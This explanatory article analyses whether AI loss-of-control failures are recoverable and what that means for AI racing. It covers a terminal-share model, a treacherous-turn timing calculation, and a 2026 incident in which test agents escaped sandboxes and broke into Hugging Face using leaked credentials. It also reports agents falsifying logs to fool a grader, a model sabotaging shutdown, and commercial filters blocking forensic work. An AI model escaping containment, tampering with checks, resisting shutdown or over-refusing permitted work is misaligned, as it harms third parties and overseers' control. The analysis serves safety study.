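# Recoverable AI loss-of-control incidents and the incentive to keep racing

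## What is a recoverable loss of control, and why does it matter to the claim that an AI race has no winner?

A recoverable loss of control is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside its limits and its operators temporarily cannot stop or correct it, but people later regain control and can still change course. After a terminal loss of control, people never regain it. American politicians often describe AI as a race with China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Racing here means developing AI faster than one would if rivals were not doing the same, with some loss of safety. Critics reply that nobody wins such a race if the machines escape control, because everyone loses. That reply is much weaker if countries can expect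 to survive the early failures than if the first serious failure is also the last.

### Alignment failure and loss of control

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The goal people give a system can also be a poor stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, a system trained on human evaluators' ratings of its answers learned to sound right more often without being right more often.

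An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and would not accept. Most failures stay small. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". No one at the company had wanted this, but an unpleasant message does not mean that operators have lost control of the system.

A loss-of-control incident occurs only if operators are unable, for a time, to stop or correct the system. Experiments have produced behaviour that could lead to one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials so that it could continue its task. The researchers ran the trials in a sealed-off environment, so they never lost control of the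 system.

People can also lose control of an AI system without any alignment failure. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) allows for "pure malfunctions", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes many AI systems interacting too fast for human overseers to step in. The argument about racing mostly concerns cases with both problems, where a system has the wrong goals and its makers cannot stop it.

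### Where the line between recoverable and terminal falls

It is tempting to sort failures by the number of dead or the size of the bill. Neither works.

In the most severe response in Gruetzemacher's scheme, governments shut down power and production to stop an AI system that is working against human control, accepting catastrophic collateral damage. He warns that loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. If the shutdown succeeded, and governments afterwards rebuilt and decided for themselves what AI to permit, this would be a recoverable failure, even though it might be the worst disaster in history.

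A loss of control is terminal if it cannot be reversed, even if nobody dies and the economy does well. For example, a society might hand decisions to AI systems until it no longer has the skills, or the collective ability, to take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts "passively ceding control" as a form of loss of control alongside active subversion by an AI. Gruetzemacher notes that irreversible outcomes need not mean extinction; they range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A terminal failure also need not leave an AI in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption for people to lose control without any machine gaining it.

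Stix and colleagues cite a small-scale example in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The deletion was serious for the company, but regaining control of the system was simple. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was also recoverable. An incident can cause permanent harm, such as deaths, even if people later regain control of the system.

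Stix and colleagues come close to this distinction when they separate a scenario's severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, from its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They searched 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They then sorted outcomes into "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction). Because they had no separate measure of persistence, they used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. A costly scenario is therefore always a persistent one on their graph, which leaves no place for a ruinous failure that people recover from or a low-cost one that they don't.

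People may also think they have recovered when they have not, so any early judgment that a loss of control was recoverable is provisional. Gruetzemacher points out that a contained system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures end.

Two more terms describe how people read an event. A near miss is an event that could have been much worse but was not, because of luck or safeguards. A warning shot is a recoverable failure that people take as evidence of a worse one to come, so a failure that everyone dismisses is not a warning shot, even if it should have been. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that worrying behaviours already appear in AI products and that people often dismiss them as "glitches".

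### The severity levels and the rival definitions

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for tracking the danger of losing control of AI. It borrows intelligence agencies' practice of watching for early signs of a threat. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose seven signs for AI, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. The scale has five severity levels above a baseline of zero.

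| Level | What observers find |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
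| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrective measures do not work, and harm spreads at scale |

These levels are closer to a national terrorism threat level than to a grade for a single accident. A government would use them to judge how worried to be overall. But they do include a threshold for reversibility, past which people can no longer restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". Verma, one of the authors, explains in the institute's Q&A that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on reversibility. People can still intervene and correct course at Level 3, but that ability may begin to break down at Level 4.

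A country that takes a destructive measure, such as wrecking a data centre, and then decides freely what to build next has recovered. This line therefore doesn't separate recoverable failures from terminal ones. Much of Level 4 is recoverable, and probably part of Level 5 is too, since it still leaves "limited containment options". Terminal failures lie somewhere at the far end of the scale.

Official definitions differ on whether a recoverable event counts as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for AI developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, has the broadest wording. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this already happens on a small scale, for instance when an AI system cheats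 on a test that its user wanted it to take honestly.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used a much stricter definition, under which control was lost only if there was "no clear path to regaining" it. The Singapore Consensus still uses that phrase. Under the 2026 edition's definition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes disasters that people can undo. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on this distinction, with emergency response for the extremely costly cases and prevention for the impossible ones.

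### The no-winner argument

The case for racing usually assumes that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who that is, and that rivals are already racing or soon will be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out these assumptions in order to dispute the conclusion that countries should race. If the assumptions hold, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

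The no-winner argument attacks the prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make it on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* they write that "it's not possible for this sort of race to have a winner" unless someone solves the technical challenges. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

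1. Racing states develop AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would.
2. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI aligned at the level of ability the race aims for, so a race is likely to end in an alignment failure and a loss of control.
3. That failure is total and shared: people never recover from it, and it ruins the state that built the system as surely as its rivals.
4. A state gains nothing by being first to its own ruin.
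5. So if alignment fails the race has no winner, and a state that understands this should prefer mutual restraint, in which rivals slow down together.

Everything after the second step depends on premise 3, and so does the political case for a treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, argues that leaders would sincerely keep a treaty because they would expect "themselves and their children" to die without it. A leader who instead expected an expensive accident would weigh the treaty differently.

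The claim that an AI race has no winner may not hold if a loss of control is only partial. If people regain control, the state that was ahead still has its researchers and data centres, and may still have its lead. Being first would then have been worth something, even after subtracting the damage.

A failure may also hurt some countries more than others. Companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they built them, and Bengio and colleagues note that the harm may occur there too. If an American system fails inside another country's power grid, the United States might come out relatively stronger. But the country that built the system could equally suffer the most, because it had integrated the system most deeply into its own economy and army. Containing the failure may also hurt some countries more than others. Gruetzemacher expects that containing a failure that has spread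 worldwide will take either coordination or action that violates other nations' sovereignty, and a country that relies more on AI loses more when someone turns it off.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair answer to part of this. Their claim is about superintelligence, meaning machines smarter than all of humanity combined, so a survivable failure of a weaker system does not refute it. But states will build the weaker systems first. A government could accept their claim about superintelligence and still race if it expected to learn from survivable failures along the way, or to stop in time.

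Refuting premise 3 would not be enough to justify racing. Rendall and colleagues also argue that a rival may overtake you and that the race may start a war, and neither risk depends on an AI escaping control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interest even of the likely winner. They count takeover by misaligned AI as only one of five routes to catastrophe, and they stress that these dangers can arise at several stages of development, including long after the first very powerful system. Premise 3 does, however, support the simplest and most persuasive version of the case against racing.

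### The terminal share

The terminal share, *q*, is the fraction of loss-of-control failures that are terminal. It helps track how far the premise holds, which is a matter of degree. In the pure form of the no-winner argument, *q* is 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a race carries a 40 percent chance of one loss-of-control failure, and let *q* be the probability that such a failure is terminal. If *q* is 1, the chance of a terminal outcome is also 40 percent. If *q* is 0.05, that chance is 2 percent, and there is a 38 percent chance of a disaster that people survive. Loss of control is equally likely in both cases, but a government would have reason to view them very differently.

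The value of *q* depends on which events count as a loss of control. Under the EU's wording, every disobedient chatbot might count, and *q* would be close to zero because minor incidents would dominate the total. If only irreversible events count, *q* is 1 by definition. An argument about racing should use the figure for serious failures of the most advanced systems, since those are the systems a race would rush into use. *q* can also change. Gruetzemacher thinks that security engineering, such as shutdown controls for power plants that only people can physically operate, could make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though very costly.

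This raises the questions of how large *q* is for the failures likely to come first, how a low *q* affects a state's incentive to race, and whether the survivors of a failure slow down. The last question matters because each new failure is another chance of a terminal one. If *q* stays at 0.05, the failures are independent, and racing continues through ten of them, the chance that at least one is terminal is about 40 percent, the same as in the single gamble where *q* was 1.

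## Are early alignment failures more likely to be survivable than terminal?

The first serious alignment failures will probably be survivable. An AI system can do a great deal of harm long before it can defeat every human attempt to regain control, and some systems are likely to misbehave at that stage. But this reasoning applies mostly to weak or short-sighted systems. It becomes less reliable as systems improve, so governments can't assume that later failures will be survivable too.

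### Why weaker systems may fail first

Developers improve AI gradually, and companies deploy each generation before the next one is ready. If a flaw in training gives a powerful system bad goals, similar flaws probably exist in weaker systems that banks, offices and armies already use. Those systems can cause trouble but can't overthrow anyone. An AI bookkeeper might embezzle, or an AI assistant might threaten its user, and either might hide the evidence badly. Similarly, many people are capable of fraud or murder and some try it, but hardly anyone could seize a country.

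Many of these systems also won't plan far ahead. A system scheming toward a long-term goal would avoid a fraud that leads its operators to shut it down next week, but a system that pursues only this week's sales target has no reason to. Such a system might trick a chief executive into handing over money, use the money to meet its target, and only then be found out. The company would lose money and switch to another system.

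Even a misaligned system with long-term aims might act too soon, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. A system that understood this would expect to lose its goals or its access before long. Let *a* be its chance of success if it acts today, *b* its chance if it acts later, and *s* the chance that its goals are still in place when the later opportunity comes. Leaving aside any penalty for failure, it does better by acting today if *a* is greater than *s* × *b*.

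Suppose an attempt has a 2 percent chance of success now (*a*) and a 60 percent chance later if the system hasn't been replaced (*b*). If the developers are almost certain to replace the system, so that its chance of remaining in place (*s*) is 1 percent, waiting gives it only a 0.6 percent chance of success. It acts now, with a 98 percent chance of failure. If *s* is 50 percent, waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of success, so it waits. Frequent replacement of models should therefore produce more failed attempts and fewer well-prepared ones.

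A large number of misaligned systems would make a premature attempt more likely still. Nobody can reliably calculate what it would take to defeat humanity, so the systems' estimates would differ, and the most overconfident system would act first. Suppose a successful takeover needs ten years of preparation, and a thousand systems estimate that time independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate would average about three and a half years, so the first attempt would come more than six years too early. With ten systems the lowest estimate would average about seven years, and with three a little over eight.

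This result depends on the errors being independent. A thousand copies of one model might all arrive at the same estimate, and would then behave more like one system than a thousand.

### Why a capable system may wait

The best-known reason to doubt that failures will come early enough to survive is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and turns on them only when it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in testing would then be poor evidence of good goals, and the first failure anyone noticed could be terminal.

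Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the one that succeeds, even though discontent and numbers grow day by day. The same could happen with AI. To seize control, a system has to overpower people, deceive them in the meantime, and judge whether it can succeed yet. If systems become good at deception and at judging their own odds before they can overpower anyone, the first attempt will probably work, even though each of these abilities improved gradually.

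The order could easily be different, though. For an AI system, judging whether it can defeat humanity may be one of the hardest forecasts there is. It would have to predict how governments, companies and rival AI systems would respond, and it could not rehearse much without risking discovery. Deception also takes practice, and a system that is still learning to deceive will leave traces.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different worry, that an AI may never be both frightening and beatable for long. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on their book's website, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence need not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to humanity did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. If developers go from harmless to unstoppable systems within a few months, they may deploy very few systems in between.

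They accept that disasters may come first, and answer the question in the page's title with "Maybe". They expect any clear disaster to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On this view, the terminal share, *q*, could be close to zero for weak systems and close to 1 for superintelligent ones, so a long run of survivable failures would be no reason to expect to survive a superintelligence's failure.

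The range of capability between a frightening AI and an unstoppable one depends on what counts as frightening. If only an attempt to take over the world counts, the range may well be narrow, since a system that can make a credible attempt is already close to succeeding. If killing many people or stealing billions counts, the range is wide, since plenty of people are dangerous but can still be stopped.

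Training could shrink even this wider range, because developers correct the misbehaviour they can see. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies retrain a system until its bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. If retraining removes clumsy and impulsive failures but leaves those in which a system waits for a better opportunity, people will see fewer incidents as systems get closer to being able to take control. A few years with few incidents would then be hard to interpret, because aligned systems would look the same from outside as systems hiding their misalignment.

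### Whether copies of one model would fail together

The AI systems in use at any one time may have a lot in common. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies, and most other organisations will rent a model rather than train their own. Competitors that do train their own have reason to imitate methods that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use one generation of AI to help build the next, so flaws could pass from one to the other.

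Some AI safety researchers conclude from this that the systems in use will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, in much the same way. If the shared flaw includes a tendency to deceive, the copies could cooperate easily, wait for the best moment and then act together. People would have no trustworthy AI to help them respond, so the first failure would be very hard to reverse.

Other researchers doubt that the systems will be so alike. Companies fine-tune general models, giving them extra training for particular jobs, and a model fine-tuned for accounting might develop different faults from one fine-tuned for drug design. Those who expect uniform failure reply that fine-tuning a very general model mostly directs its existing abilities and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

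A better objection is that, even if the copies are identical, similarity alone does not produce a sudden jump in ability. If their abilities grow gradually, then between deceiving nobody and coordinating a flawless revolt they will pass through a stage where they try to deceive people and do it badly. Humans are also very similar to one another, and they regularly catch each other lying. On this account, people will miss the warning only if AI skips the clumsy stage, and the fact that models are copied gives no reason to think it will.

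The objectors list five ways in which a warning could arrive:

1. A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something that makes the danger of stronger versions obvious.
2. A misaligned system attempts a deception and bungles it.
3. A misaligned system that faces replacement gambles on a plan it expects to fail.
4. Researchers show convincingly that a system is misaligned.
5. Another AI system exposes it.

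Similarity clearly weakens the fifth, since copies with the same goals have little reason to inform on each other. The other side argues that it also weakens the second and third, because a coordinated plan is harder to disrupt and a system that expects a like-minded successor loses little when its developers replace it. In the calculation above, such a successor raises *s*, because the goals outlast the system that held them. This is a serious problem for the idea that misaligned systems will act early at poor odds, because that idea assumes replacement is a threat to them.

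The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a warning. The objectors count a deceptive model that researchers catch in testing. Their opponents count only real harm from a system in use, arguing that laboratory evidence already exists and has changed few minds. Both sides could agree that people may never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but they would still disagree about whether smaller frauds and acts of sabotage will come first. The objectors seem to be right that they will, because copies of a model in different jobs have different opportunities to misbehave, and a hidden long-term goal doesn't rid a model of minor faults.

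Similarity may affect how bad a failure is more than when it comes. If every copy has the same fault, operators everywhere have to shut down or replace the same system at once, and they can't hand its work to a sound one. That would raise *q* even if the failure came early.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect a serious but limited AI disaster and think an overwhelming one is far less likely. The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran in May and June of that year. It asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.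 Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurred, was as likely as not to come by 2035.

They also considered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1 percent chance of happening by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid.

The survey supports the expectation that limited disasters will come first, but it can't supply a value for *q*. Dividing the second set of numbers by the first gives between 2 and 8 percent, but the two questions don't measure the same kind of event. The smaller disaster need not involve any loss of control, and the causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The larger disaster might still be recoverable, and a permanent loss of control in which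 nobody died would not count as one.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has somewhat more relevant forecasts because they are specifically about AI malfunctions. In autumn 2025, its users gave an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 40 percent chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. An ordinary software fault would qualify under either question, so these figures probably overstate the chance of an alignment failure on that scale.

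Loss of control featured more directly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study that used interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters to find events that would change people's minds about AI risk. One was a "power-seeking" warning shot, in which developers had to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it did something like hacking, copying itself or seizing resources. Another was a warning shot in which AI systems took away people's ordinary rights on a large scale, for instance through an asset freeze that affected 1 percent of a country's population for over a year.

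The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if that second event happened as if it didn't. A fright could make governments more careful, but these experts apparently gave more weight to the event as evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had hoped. Only a handful of them answered, so the size of the effect means little. Their reasoning is sound, though, because a failure that people survive can lower their estimate of *q* and still raise their estimate of the total danger by showing that such failures happen.

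### Surviving the first failure and surviving them all

The claim that the first failure will be survivable is much weaker than the claim that all of them will be, but people often conflate the two. The weaker claim is enough for a state that plans to race until something goes badly wrong and then stop, but not for one that expects to keep racing through repeated failures.

The earlier example used ten failures and a *q* of 5 percent. In general, the chance of surviving *n* independent failures is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is terminal is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 3 percent, that chance is 26 percent over ten failures and passes 50 percent at the twenty-third.

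| Terminal share (*q*) | After 1 failure | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

The table shows the chance that at least one failure has been terminal. It assumes that *q* stays fixed, which is unlikely. People may lower *q* by learning from each failure. More capable systems may raise it, and both the treacherous turn and Yudkowsky and Soares's position imply that they would.

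If *q* rises with each failure, most of the danger can come late. Suppose the first failure has only a 0.1 percent chance of being terminal, and the chance doubles with each failure after that. The first five failures together carry a risk of about 3 percent, so people would very probably survive them and might feel reassured. Ten failures together carry a risk of 72 percent, and the tenth alone has a 51 percent chance of being terminal.

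### How little survival proves

Suppose the world does come through ten loss-of-control failures, none of them terminal. Statisticians would ask how high *q* could be without making that record very surprising. A common standard is to reject any value of *q* under which ten survivals in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a *q* of about 26 percent. So ten survived failures, at 95 percent confidence, rule out only values above roughly one in four. (The match with the 26 percent in the previous calculation is a coincidence. That figure was the risk over ten failures together, and this one is a ceiling on the risk of each.)

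Establishing that *q* is low would take a much longer record, which nobody would want to collect. By the same standard, showing that *q* is below 3 percent takes 99 survived failures and no terminal one, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299.

After ten survivals, the best guess for *q*, the chance that a failure is terminal, is lower than the ceiling. Someone who began by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely should now put the chance that the next failure is terminal at one in twelve, or about 8 percent, and the chance of at least one terminal failure in the next ten at 48 percent. That starting point is probably too pessimistic for today's systems, since there are good reasons to think that a chatbot cannot permanently disempower humanity. But those reasons depend on an argument about what weak systems can do, and the ten survivals add little support to it.

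These calculations also treat the next failure as a draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. If the ten failures came from systems that could not hide their mistakes, they are weak evidence about a system that can. Recoveries from the 2026 incidents have the same limitation.

### The survivorship problem

Any record of survival may have a deeper problem, because nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of the worst catastrophes. "Anthropic" refers to reasoning from the fact that one exists. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

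The paper's main example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of a thousand planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study the past, and on 50 of those, or one in eleven, they would find traces of an eruption. Survivors who took that frequency at face value would, on this argument, understate the true chance of one in two by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for more lethal events.

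If the argument is right, it could apply to AI. A world where loss-of-control failures were frequent and usually fatal would probably have seen very few of them if it had survived, and its people might conclude that such failures were rare. The effect would be weaker for terminal failures that leave people alive, because those people might still be able to record what happened.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 comes from starting with a known risk and working out what record the survivors would find. In the real world, people have the record and must estimate an unknown risk. Life's long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Taking that evidence into account cancels the distortion, so the historical frequency is a fair guide.

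Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of planet. The chance of an eruption in each period is one in two on the dangerous kind and one in eleven on the safer kind. On both, people survive an eruption 10 percent of the time. Among planets whose inhabitants look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption, the safer kind outnumber the dangerous kind by about 72 to 1, because so few dangerous planets get through eleven periods with only one eruption. This is true even though one eruption is a typical record for a dangerous planet that has survived. The 10 percent chance of surviving that eruption applies to both kinds, so it cancels out of the ratio.

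Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike the people on Earth, she could have seen a fatal eruption there and lived to report it. But she and the Earthlings have the same record, and Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion from it, even though the Earthlings could not have seen anything else.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. Suppose a player picks one of two six-chamber revolvers at random, one holding a single bullet and the other five, and pulls the trigger once. A player who survives should conclude that the gun was five times as likely to be the safer one as the more dangerous one, even though a player who died could not have concluded anything.

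The objection depends on a contested view about what people may infer from their own existence. Thomas limits the claim to the case in which only one world exists, and expects some philosophers to dispute a step in the comparison between the Martian and an ordinary observer of coin flips. Still, Thomas has the stronger argument, because evidence doesn't become worthless just because the person who has it could not have been around to see the alternative.

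The dispute matters less for the terminal share because it is mostly about how often disasters strike, whereas *q* measures how likely a disaster is to be final once it has struck. To account for lethality, Ćirković and colleagues use the same mathematics as the calculation above. Their formula for a series of disasters multiplies together the chances of surviving each one, and they note that the more disasters a world has survived, the less lethal those disasters can have been. Ten survived failures therefore put the ceiling on *q* at about 26 percent for a human survivor and a Martian alike. Both would have the same trouble applying that ceiling to a system stronger than those involved in the ten failures.

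## What do the incidents of 2026 show about recoverability?

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI systems they were testing had attacked other people's computers. People regained control every time, and the reported damage is modest. This supports the expectation that people will survive early failures. It is weaker evidence that people could recover from a more determined system, because nobody has found that these systems fought to stay in control, and some attacks ended before anyone noticed them.

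### From the first signs to the break-in

The most serious case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps on a computer by itself) has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents work in "sandboxes", virtual computers that should have no link to the internet or to one another. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to find out the most its models could do.

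The first signs of trouble came during training, two months before the break-in. On May 12, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had also gained access to the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders in charge of security incidents still didn't know about the message board in early July.

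On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents carried on until their own traffic crashed the service on July 4. Security staff then discovered the intrusion, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7.

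OpenAI had recovered from one loss of control, but the recovery lasted about a day. On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them with the rest. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines less than 13 hours after they first ran their own code on a server there.

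### Who noticed, and how much damage the agents did

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out real threats. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, when it still did not know whose agents they were.

On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still loose in its research network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's machines, and an alert that day led the company to investigate and start stopping the tests. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two. The software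 developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also got into four accounts on other services.

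The agents could have done much more harm. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never went into use. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a "dry run", a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out. The agents' caution, rather than any barrier, seems to have prevented damage from these commands.

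Hugging Face needed AI to recover from the attack as well as to detect it, because the record was too long for people to read quickly. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

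### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. They came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the second message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

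The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated grader. The agents believed this grader would read the log of their actions and fail them for cheating. Hugging Face had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. OpenAI wasn't using a grader of that kind, so the agents could simply have handed in their answers.

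Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

This looks much like the short-sighted misbehaviour expected from early systems (see the previous section). The agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote out their intentions in the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents tampered with their logs to deceive the grader, with no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

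The agents' cooperation is more troubling. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical", and says that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. So copies of a model don't always act alike, but a few dissenting copies were not enough to stop the rest.

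The attack ended after a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 Universal Time on July 12. They included all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped. They think some outside process probably killed them, because no agent had mentioned that so many were about to run out of budget. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so it presumably wasn't trying to end it.

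Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Those agents put up little resistance. One noticed that its access had failed, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to come back.

OpenAI's own clean-up took longer. On July 20 it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 it had to shut down another version it had missed.

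### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked for it, but they could examine only part of what happened. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own machines on July 19. Almost all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response and the quality of its safeguards. It excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for judging how lucky people were.

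The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important cuts. They estimate they saw just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the week they studied. At least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples they found looked like small experiments, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

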